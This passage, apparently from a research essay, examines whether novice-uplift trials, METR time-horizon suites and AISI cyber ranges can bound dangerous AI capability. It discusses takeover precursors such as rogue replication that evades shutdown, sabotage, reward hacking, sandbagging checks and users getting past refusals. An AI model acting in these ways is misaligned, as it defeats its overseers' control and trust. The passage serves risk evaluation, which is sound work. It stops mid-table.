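The premise would hold if people always knew when to accept the model's advice. They would keep every right answer and replace a wrong one only when they had something better. To see what happens when they don't, suppose that a model answers a novice's question correctly with probability m. The novice keeps a share k of the right answers and corrects a share r of the wrong ones. Then

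chance that the final answer is right = m × k + (1 − m) × r

A novice who leaves a key detail out of a question, or describes a healthy cell culture as a dying one, gets a lower m than a tester would with a carefully written question. If the novice distrusts the model's answer and follows a web page instead, k is lower.

A novice who asks perfectly still has to correct enough wrong answers to make up for the right ones they discard. If the model is right half the time, they must correct the same share of its wrong answers as they discard of its right ones. If it is right 90% of the time, a novice who discards 5% of the right answers must correct 45% of the wrong ones to break even. Few novices could do that, since the questions a strong model gets wrong are usually hard. The premise therefore gets harder to satisfy as models improve, and it is more plausible for an expert than for a novice.

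### Novices on computer-based biology tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) scored people with models, people without them, and models alone. The team, mainly from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single coding or design task under one of these two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models could consult several leading ones of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

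Using models raised people's accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%. The reported fourfold improvement refers to the odds of a correct answer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, which was above the experts' average. On most of the task sets with data, however, the best model working alone scored higher than people using models.

| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone | Novices' score as a multiple of the models' |
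|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | 0.51 |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% | 0.70 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average of models) | 1.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | 1.32 |

On the molecular biology questions, the novices answered about half as many correctly as the models did alone. A tester who treated the novices' score of 25.3% as a ceiling on what the models could do would have underestimated them by about half.

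The participants' notes suggest why they fell short. About 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. But checking helps only people who can tell which answer is better. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. They suggest that relying too little on the models may partly explain the gap. This is a correlation, and it would reverse on tasks where the models are usually wrong.

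The novices clearly beat the models only on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that going back and forth with a model is particularly useful on open-ended problems. But the novices may have done better for other reasons. A few of them found the exact questions posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on this test early. The novices could also search the web and compare several models, while each model answered from a single prompt.

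For the written questions, the researchers gave each model one prompt with no worked examples. An agent with a browser and several hours might have done better, so the table probably understates how far a model working alone could outscore novices. The novices' scores may also be low, since most novices on the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for doing well. On most task sets, their scores were still rising as they spent longer with the models.

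One long virology task gave the opposite result. Novices with models scored 53.4%, slightly below the 58.2% of those with only the internet. The researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, so the task tested how well people could read it, but they didn't give the paper to the models they tested alone. They also scored a model's refusal as zero. A person can rephrase a refused request or try another model, and 89.6% of participants showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. People therefore contribute by getting past refusals, but this advantage disappears when testers use a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

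### Evidence from other kinds of work

The biology result fits a wider pattern in comparisons of people, AI and the two together on many ordinary tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination beat the better of the two when people were stronger than the AI and fell short of it when the AI was stronger, as expected from the arithmetic above.

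Most of the systems in that review were older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built a pipeline of AI agents that finds new experiments on generative AI, extracts the results and updates the averages. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI beat people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the person or the AI, whichever did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). If scores follow a bell curve, the combination's average score would be lower than about 64% of the better performer's scores.

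This average is weaker evidence against the premise than it looks. The person sometimes outperformed the model, and a person and model together may do worse than a skilled person alone but still better than the model alone. Taking the higher of two noisy averages also overstates how good the better performer is, so part of the combination's shortfall may be a statistical artefact. The results vary widely between experiments, and the researchers have audited only small samples of their agents' work.

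The direction of the effect still matters for tests of dangerous capabilities, because testers choose novices who lack the relevant knowledge, while leading models now outscore specialists on written virology tests. A novice trial built on such questions is therefore close to the case in which combinations of a person and an AI do worst. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though they call this analysis exploratory. In a chatbot trial, everything passes through the novice, including the parts the model does better.

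### What a person supplies in a laboratory

The comparison reverses when a task needs physical work. A chatbot can't move liquid between tubes, so by itself it would have scored zero on the lab tasks in the Active Site trial, where some novices succeeded. If a model has no equipment and no way to get any, the premise holds easily. But the second half of OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology describes a model connected to equipment. The limit then depends on how much of the person's contribution something else can replace: handling samples, reading results, choosing what to try next, and providing access to specialised tools, materials and money.

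#### Handling samples

Robots already do some of the handling. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes GPT-5 working with the automated laboratory of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, with the results of each round of experiments informing the next. This cut the cost of making proteins outside living cells by 40%. But people had built the laboratory and set the goal, and tuning an established process on machines designed for such work is easier than starting a new one.

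A model can also contribute more to laboratory work than a beginner could use. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes to a procedure for copying DNA that made it 79 times as efficient. A trial that counts how many beginners complete a procedure would not detect a model's ability to improve the procedure.

The GPT-6.2 system card, which Turner quotes, describes a more demanding test by Sequitur Research. In a simulated laboratory, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its first findings. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no further guidance once a run had started.

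The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which is sensible for an upper bound because a model that fails with every resource available would probably also fail with fewer. But a simulated experiment can go wrong only in the ways its designers programmed, so success in it doesn't show that the model would succeed with real samples. A failure might also come from a flaw in the simulator. OpenAI calls the test exploratory and has not yet settled on a threshold for "concerning uplift", a term that doesn't quite fit a test in which the model wasn't helping anyone.

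#### Reading results and choosing the next step

An agent running a laboratory also has to interpret the results of its experiments. OpenAI released BioBasicsBench on 6 November 2026 to test this ability. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. Benchmarks built from the figures in scientific papers may leave out the ambiguous images and conflicting observations that are common in everyday lab work. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese report on the benchmark, adds that OpenAI drew the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. The tasks include photographs of gels and bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings.

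Many participants in the Active Site trial never showed a model an image of their work. An agent connected to a camera could get images without anyone remembering to take a photograph, but it would still have to interpret them correctly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short.

Models seem weaker at deciding what to do after reading a result. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is separate from LAB-Bench, contains 20 tasks built from the records of real projects in drug discovery and genomics. In each task, the agent saw what the laboratory knew at one point in the project and had to choose the next experiment. Each task had 20 to 22 scoring criteria, based on what the laboratory actually decided and checked by biologists. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. GPT-6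 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while three other agents scored between 18% and 30%.

When given one-sentence hints, the agents often turned out to have the knowledge they needed. In such cases, a person could help a great deal with little effort, and a person using the model might well outscore the model alone. But the person would have to know which hint to give, and a novice usually wouldn't.

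An agent could also lose marks for proposing an experiment that differed from the laboratory's choice but was equally good, so the 40.8% score may understate how often the agent chose well. Each agent attempted each task only once. Gamow Labs, the company that produced the benchmark, is looking for partners in this kind of work.

#### Rebuilding specialist tools

Specialists contribute access to software, among other things. Researchers use biological AI tools to design proteins and other molecules, but some developers withhold the code, either to sell the tool or to control who can use it. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could rebuild such tools from published descriptions. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, gave four agents the training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. Each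 attempt had 12 hours on one graphics processor, without internet access. The team scored each rebuilt tool on a single measure, as a percentage of the original's score.

| Tool | What it does | Best score with the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unnamed closed-source tool | Designs small molecules | 101.4% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | Finds protein sequences to fit a given structure | 112.5% | $19.22 |
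| RFdiffusion3 | Generates new protein structures | 60.0%, leaving out attempts that copied known structures | $31.24 |

All four agents roughly matched the closed-source tool, even though withholding its code was supposed to prevent this. Scores above 100% mean an agent optimized that one measure more than the original developers had reason to, and the rebuilt tools may be worse in other respects. Some of the success may come from memory. An automated check found signs of recalled details in 24 of the 72 attempts, 17 of them on ProteinMPNN, the oldest tool and the one most often copied. Recall makes it harder to predict how agents would do with an unfamiliar tool, but it makes no difference to an attacker who wants ProteinMPNN whether the agent remembered the code or worked it out.

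The failures on RFdiffusion3 don't set an upper bound. When the researchers ran the tool's own training code under the same limits, it scored zero, so 12 hours may have been too short. The scores also varied widely. Claude Opus 5's three attempts with the full paper scored 7.4%, 60.0% and 1.1%, so a tester who ran only one attempt would most likely have reported that the agent could barely start. Even the 60% attempt was poor, because none or almost none of its structures contained a beta sheet, a feature found in nearly all of the original tool's output. GPT-5.6 Sol got high scores by returning near-copies of known structures, which Muthupandiyan and colleagues count as a failure to do the task.

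The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether a person would have helped or hindered the agents. It does show that agents can now do, for tens of dollars, some work that used to need specialists. The researchers contrast this with OpenFold, a project in which dozens of academics retrained the protein-prediction system AlphaFold2 from scratch, though that was a much larger job. The researchers also gave the agents training data and computing power, which an agent on its own would have to find. A molecule that is valid on a computer may also do nothing in a living cell.

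### What a novice trial can limit

Whether a novice trial can limit the model alone depends on what the task requires and on what the agent has access to.

| Kind of task | What the novice contributes | What the novices' failure implies about the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions and plans | Some persistence, but often loses right answers | Very little, since the model may do much better |
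| Design and coding on a computer | Goals and some checking, often at the cost of speed | Very little if the agent can use the same tools |
| Choosing the next step in research | A useful hint, if the novice knows enough to give one | Uncertain, because the person could raise or lower the result |
| Bench work by an agent with no equipment, money or helpers | The hands | A real limit, if the other premises hold |
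| Bench work by an agent that can use robots or pay a technician | Hands that may be worse than the replacement | Little, since the agent may do much better |

Testers don't need the premise for work on a computer, because they can give the agent the same tasks and measure how it does. This usually costs far less than paying people for weeks. The human trial is still useful for measuring misuse, and the higher of the two scores is the safer estimate of what someone with access to the model could achieve.

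Testers can't avoid the premise so easily in a laboratory, where most tasks combine planning with hands-on work. In the DNA task that Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined, only 20% of the 60 novices succeeded, because some chose an unworkable approach and others made mistakes in the lab work. An agent directing a trained technician would have its own success rate at each stage. If the agent planned correctly 90% of the time and the technician succeeded 90% of the time, the overall rate would be 81%. These percentages are hypothetical, but the novices' 20% doesn't rule them out.

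A closer test would have a trained technician follow an agent's instructions without adding judgement or correcting mistakes. This would remove the effect of a novice's clumsiness and misunderstandings while keeping the physical difficulty of the work. The test would still provide the agent with a laboratory and a willing helper, so testers would need to examine separately whether it could get them itself.

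## Automated task suites used to limit autonomous capability

When a task is done on a computer, testers can give it directly to the agent, without a novice. They connect the model to tools, let it work without help, and usually have a program check the result.

A biological task list follows the steps of a particular harm, while suites for testing autonomy contain mostly ordinary software work, arranged by how long it takes a skilled person. Testers who use such a suite to set an upper bound on what an agent can do assume that causing a catastrophe alone would take long and complicated work, whatever the route. If so, they only have to show that the agent can't yet manage work of that length, and don't have to list the routes. The argument fails if there is a short, simple route to severe harm.

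### METR's levels and the one-hour limit

In 2024, METR published an example protocol for such tests. It addressed AI systems that could carry out a harmful project from start to finish without people slowing them down, either alone or by hiring or manipulating people to help. The idea could still come from a criminal who had stolen the model. The protocol didn't cover the risk that a model's advice would help amateurs make weapons.

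The protocol sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Tasks at level L take between 4^L and 4^(L+1) minutes, about four times as long as those at the level below. At level 0, the agent answers a quick question. At level 3, it might build a phishing site with a plausible domain and login page. At level 6, it might find a vulnerability in a network, write a worm that exploits it, and turn the network into a botnet.

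To score an agent, testers average its success rate at each level and add the averages to get L. They then convert L into a time horizon in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

METR worked through several invented agents, including these three.

| Time a person needs | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4–15 minutes | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| 15–60 minutes | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
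| 1–4 hours | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| 4–16 hours | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 16–64 hours | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 64–256 hours | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| L (the sum) | 3.34 | 4.47 | 3.7 |
| H | 1.7 hours | 8.2 hours | 2.8 hours |

For agent A, the sum is 1 + 0.94 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.34. Raising four to that power gives about 103 minutes, or 1.7 hours. At that length, the agent's failures on shorter tasks balance its successes on longer ones.

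Agent C's horizon is about a third of agent B's, but C completes one in five of the longest tasks and B completes none. If the botnet is the danger, C is the more worrying agent. A limit on H therefore limits an agent's overall performance, but an agent with uneven abilities can stay under it and still sometimes complete a far harder task. METR conceded that the hours a task takes a person are not a great measure of its difficulty for a model, or of the danger.

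METR had no general rule it felt able to defend for turning scores into precautions, but it offered one "very conservative" claim. If a model's time horizon was below one hour, it seemed unlikely that keeping, using or releasing the model, or building a version with up to four times the effective compute, would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm.

The claim applied only if testers had followed the rest of the protocol. They had to improve the agent on practice tasks until another team could not quickly and predictably do better. The computing budget for each task had to be at least twice the cost of the human labour it would replace. Someone also had to read the transcripts of imperfect runs to check whether a fault in the task had caused the agent to fail. If the 95% confidence interval for the score included the danger threshold, the testers had to either run more trials until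 it no longer did or treat the model as above the threshold. Under this last rule, the developer has to show that the model is below the threshold, as an upper bound requires.

The one-hour limit was soon out of date. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour and a half when measured with METR's next method.

### The 50% time horizon

In March 2025, METR introduced a method that fits a curve to an agent's results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. An agent then makes six separate attempts at each task. If t is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

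log-odds of success = a − b × log(t)

The 50% time horizon is the human completion time t at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon describes task difficulty rather than how long the agent works. The people are skilled but new to the project, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new employee could do in two hours.

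GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would clearly help on the tasks with mixed results. They might also help on some of the tasks it always failed, because six failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 39%.

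### The 20-hour limit

In November 2025, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. It used the results to limit what OpenAI's models might be able to do over the next six months. METR looked at two developments that it regards as precursors of an AI takeover:

- AI research automation, in which AI makes researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without it, or otherwise sets off a rapid intelligence explosion;
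- rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources it needs to operate independently of people, and evades attempts to shut it down.

The argument had four steps:

1. Measure the model. On 170 tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.
2. Project the trend. METR resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible starting points and growth rates for OpenAI's models. It also allowed for OpenAI having had equally capable models in-house before the release. The 97.5th percentile of the projections was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.
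3. Allow for other ways of projecting. METR believed that most of them would give an upper bound below 20 hours, provided there was no algorithmic breakthrough or especially large increase in computing.
4. Compare the result with the threats. METR judged that a model with a horizon below 20 hours would still fall short of both.

For research automation, the last step depends on how much supervision an agent needs. If checking and correcting an agent's code takes a programmer a fraction r of the time needed to write it, the programmer can become at most 1/r times as fast, even if the agent works instantly. METR thought r would exceed 10% in at least some areas, so a tenfold gain would require agents that do nearly all the engineering with minimal oversight. METR did not expect agents that still failed half the time on 20-hour tasks to be able to do this.

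METR argued that rogue replication would require an agent to perform much more complex operations very reliably while hiding from the police and fraud investigators. The gap between benchmarks and the messy real world made rogue replication seem even less likely.

#### What a 50% horizon leaves open

METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon. In that case, the curve takes a simple form:

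odds of success on a task of length t = H / t

With the worst-case 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, an agent would complete a 20-hour task about 40% of the time, a 40-hour task 25% of the time, and a 160-hour task about 8% of the time. The 160-hour figure extrapolates well beyond METR's tasks, but it shows that a task must be much longer than the 50% horizon before the chance of success becomes negligible.

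The 20-hour argument is therefore about reliable performance. It suits a project such as hiding from investigators, where one serious mistake would end the project. But if many copies of an agent try and only one has to succeed, an 8% success rate could be more than enough.

#### Assurances from OpenAI

METR could not check everything that might make the measurement misleading, so it relied on statements from OpenAI. The company said that:

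- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- it knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results, and had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically;
- it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

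OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour figure. METR took all of these statements as true without independently verifying them. Some of them support the elicitation premise, and outsiders have little information with which to check them. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report.

#### Checks on the measurement

METR also checked whether its tests might have underestimated the model. Its concerns included *reward hacking*, in which a model gets credit for a task by cheating, and the *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. METR also varied the model's budget of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

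| Possible reason for underestimating the model | What METR did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some tasks were broken or ambiguous | Removed seven of them | Horizon of 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Cheating runs counted as failures | Counted them as successes | Horizon of 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Too few tokens | Allowed 32 million per attempt, its highest budget so far | Only modest gains beyond 5 million |
| A poor scaffold | Tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold | Horizon estimated below one hour |
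| Too few hard tasks | Scored an imaginary agent with the best result that any agent got on each task | About 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the problem tasks |

METR also read the model's reasoning and found no sign of sandbagging, although it called this evidence weak. None of the corrections comes close to 20 hours, so the measurement is robust for this model.

The imaginary agent shows a problem with using the suite to test later models, which is that the suite could not measure a horizon as long as the 20-hour limit. Even with the luckiest result on every task, the agent's horizon is below 20 hours. A real model at the limit would have solved nearly every task, leaving METR few failures from which to estimate its horizon.

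#### From benchmarks to the world

A score on software tasks sets an upper bound on what an agent could do in the world only if the tasks are no harder for it than real work. METR thought agents rarely do as well in practice as on benchmarks, so it treated the benchmark estimates as rough upper bounds on real ability. It cited agents that solved hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

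The software tasks also did not measure every dangerous ability. METR left out the risk that AI agents might sabotage work inside an AI company because it had struggled to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover. It acknowledged that sabotage could contribute to a takeover without either precursor. The accidents at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike suggest that an agent with privileged access might do severe damage without 20 hours of difficult work.

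### How the projection fared

In January 2026, two months after the report, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). With the new suite, the estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, although the models themselves had not changed. A horizon in hours therefore depends on the suite. If the November projection rose by 11% to 55%, as the estimates for the two recent models did, it would be between 15 and 21 hours on the new suite.

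OpenAI's models stayed well below the projection at first. In February 2026, *AGI Progress Journal*, a blog that tracks these measurements, recorded time horizons of 394 minutes for GPT-5.2 and 390 minutes for its successor GPT-5.3-Codex, or about six and a half hours each. These figures are slightly uncertain because METR corrected an error in its calculations in March. By its May update, METR had added GPT-5.4 but had no horizon for the newer GPT-5.5, so its chart can't show whether OpenAI's strongest model that spring was within the projection.

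Anthropic's models advanced faster. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months later, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it a horizon of about 12 hours. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the best model at the end of 2026 would have a horizon of 24 hours. By early March she thought her predictions for software had been much too conservative.

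In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. This does not refute METR's projection of 13 hours 25 minutes, which covered only OpenAI. But that figure would have failed as a ceiling for the whole industry at about the date it was meant to cover, or at best come close to failing after allowing for the change of task suite.

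#### The end of the suite's range

The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so as early as February 2026, METR could not rule out from its data that a publicly available model was above 20 hours. METR's 2024 protocol would have required a developer relying on a 20-hour limit to run more tests until the interval fell below the limit, or to treat the model as over it.

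More attempts at the same tasks would not have narrowed the interval much, because the suite had few tasks left that the model couldn't do. Cotra reports that the suite included 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, because a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured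 at nine hours could then have a true horizon of about 20 hours.

Even if the human completion times were accurate, the same proportional increase in task length would not always make tasks harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's projection used the horizon's growth over past years as a guide to the next six months, but some of that growth came while models were in the easier range between two and 30 minutes.

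Longer tasks with properly measured completion times would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks.

### Harder tasks and tests of judgement

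In the autumn, METR added tasks to its suite that it estimated would take people far longer than the original ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

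Most of these tasks still have results that a program can check. Developers can train models heavily on such work because they can reward every correct answer automatically. In much of research, however, it may take months to find out whether a new direction was worth pursuing, and people may disagree about it even then.

METR therefore added some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's report of the results. In one task, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

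These failures are more relevant to research automation than results from another set of programming tasks would be. An AI system that can't tell a useful experiment from a useless one probably can't run a research programme by itself. But the result is weak as an upper bound. Faisal notes that there are few judgement tasks and that most human times in the new suite are estimates. Matt Putz of METR calls judgement tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

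The results are also changing quickly. In the evaluation-design task, METR rated the work of models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and Claude Opus 5.5's work "borderline above the bar". METR's staff still had no use for the designs, but a developer could not safely assume that the next model would fail in the same way.

### What remains of the 20-hour argument

The November 2025 argument mainly assumed that OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours for six months, and that a model below 20 hours could neither automate AI research nor replicate on its own. The six months are over, and the first assumption no longer describes the leading models. By Faisal's account, they can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Although the suite has changed twice since November 2025, nobody can show that these models are below 20 hours on the old scale.

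The second premise may still be true, but it now applies only to weaker models. METR chose 20 hours because its projections stayed below that figure and it thought models would become dangerous only at some higher one. It never said that a model above 20 hours could do these things, so crossing the limit removes a reason to think a model is safe without showing that it is dangerous.

A developer could try to rebuild the argument with a higher limit. It would have to state how long a horizon would be enough for each threat and test the model on tasks well beyond that length. It could also rely more on the gap between benchmarks and real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds support for this gap in internal data from OpenAI and Google. But an average gap across everyday work would not limit what an agent could do on the particular tasks a harmful project required.

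#### Looking at research directly

For AI research, METR has turned to evidence from inside a company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is already speeding up the work there. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase.

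A doubling in how fast models improve may not be safely below the 2025 report's tenfold threshold, which is for how fast researchers work. Researchers who work ten times as fast still have to wait for computers to run their experiments, so models might improve at much less than ten times the old rate. METR also observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Outsiders can't easily check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

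METR's tests of individual models have also moved away from a single horizon. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 over ten working days using five tasks. One was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) also drew on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic. METR judged the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

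That finding resembles the 2025 conclusion on research but is based on different evidence. In 2025, METR gave a number that later measurements could contradict. The newer judgement is based on a few difficult tasks and what the company's staff say about their work, so it depends more on the people who weigh the evidence. Both 2026 evaluations were about AI research, so there is no comparable update on rogue replication.

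### Cyber tasks at the AI Security Institute

Weak judgement is less of an obstacle in hacking than in research, because an agent can usually tell whether it has broken into a system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability with its own time horizons. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes its suite, in which agents find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and had experts estimate times for the rest. It focuses on the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%.

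Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes by this measure. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not say whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The suite's longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. Because there were so few failures, AISI could set a lower limit on the two models' ability but had little evidence for an upper one.

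The models managed this with only 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold, limits that AISI sets so that it can compare new models with old ones. AISI says that results under these limits understate what the models can do. When it lifted the token cap, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth long task on every attempt, and success rates across the suite became too high to calculate a horizon. The published horizons are useful for following the trend, but an attacker with a larger budget could do better than they indicate.

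#### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI also tests agents on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated company networks. The agent starts with access to the network and has to plan and carry out a long attack. In a range called "The Last Ones", the attack has 32 steps. An agent that can solve individual puzzles might fail because it has to keep track of what it finds and use it many steps later.

| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
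|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | No completion |

A later version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", which the version AISI tested before the model's release had failed. A developer who had treated the earlier failure as a limit on the model's capability would have had to withdraw that claim. Testing only once for each new model name would have missed the change.

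The ranges are easier than many real targets because they are small networks with no active defences, and the agent doesn't have to find its own way in. AISI says the results do not show how the models would do against defended systems, and it is building ranges with active defences. An agent that fails on an undefended network would probably fail on a defended one too, so the first ranges could have supported an upper bound while models kept failing them. Models now complete both ranges, so the results provide lower bounds instead.

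The token budget also matters more on AISI's ranges than in METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where the model gained little beyond 5 million tokens. AISI gave agents up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the cap in its smaller tasks. Recent models benefited most from the larger budgets, and performance would probably have kept improving beyond 100 million tokens.

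## Experiments on capability that tests miss

AISI's agents were still improving when they reached the token limit, so their scores depended partly on how much the testers were willing to spend. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance testers got from a model and the performance somebody could get from it. Researchers can measure part of this gap by giving the same model the same tasks with better tools, more training or a larger budget, and seeing how much the score rises.

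### Better tools and more training

In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes small programs with security flaws for models to exploit. Some had a buffer overflow, which lets an attacker write data beyond the memory reserved for it. A full exploit scored 1.0 and a partial one scored less. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05, and Meta concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

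Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought Meta had made the tasks unrealistically hard. In Meta's tests, the model saw a program's source code and had to reply with an input that would break it, without first writing out any reasoning. Their system, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length, look up parts of the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. The model could take up to 16 steps, and an automatic checker confirmed any success. With this help, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.71 with a single attempt and 1.00 with ten.

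Barnett and Thiergart describe this as a rise from 5% of the flaws exploited to 71% and then 100%. Those percentages are actually scores that include partial credit. When Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's prompt, every success was partial, so complete exploits probably increased even more than the scores did.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
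|---|---|---|---|---|
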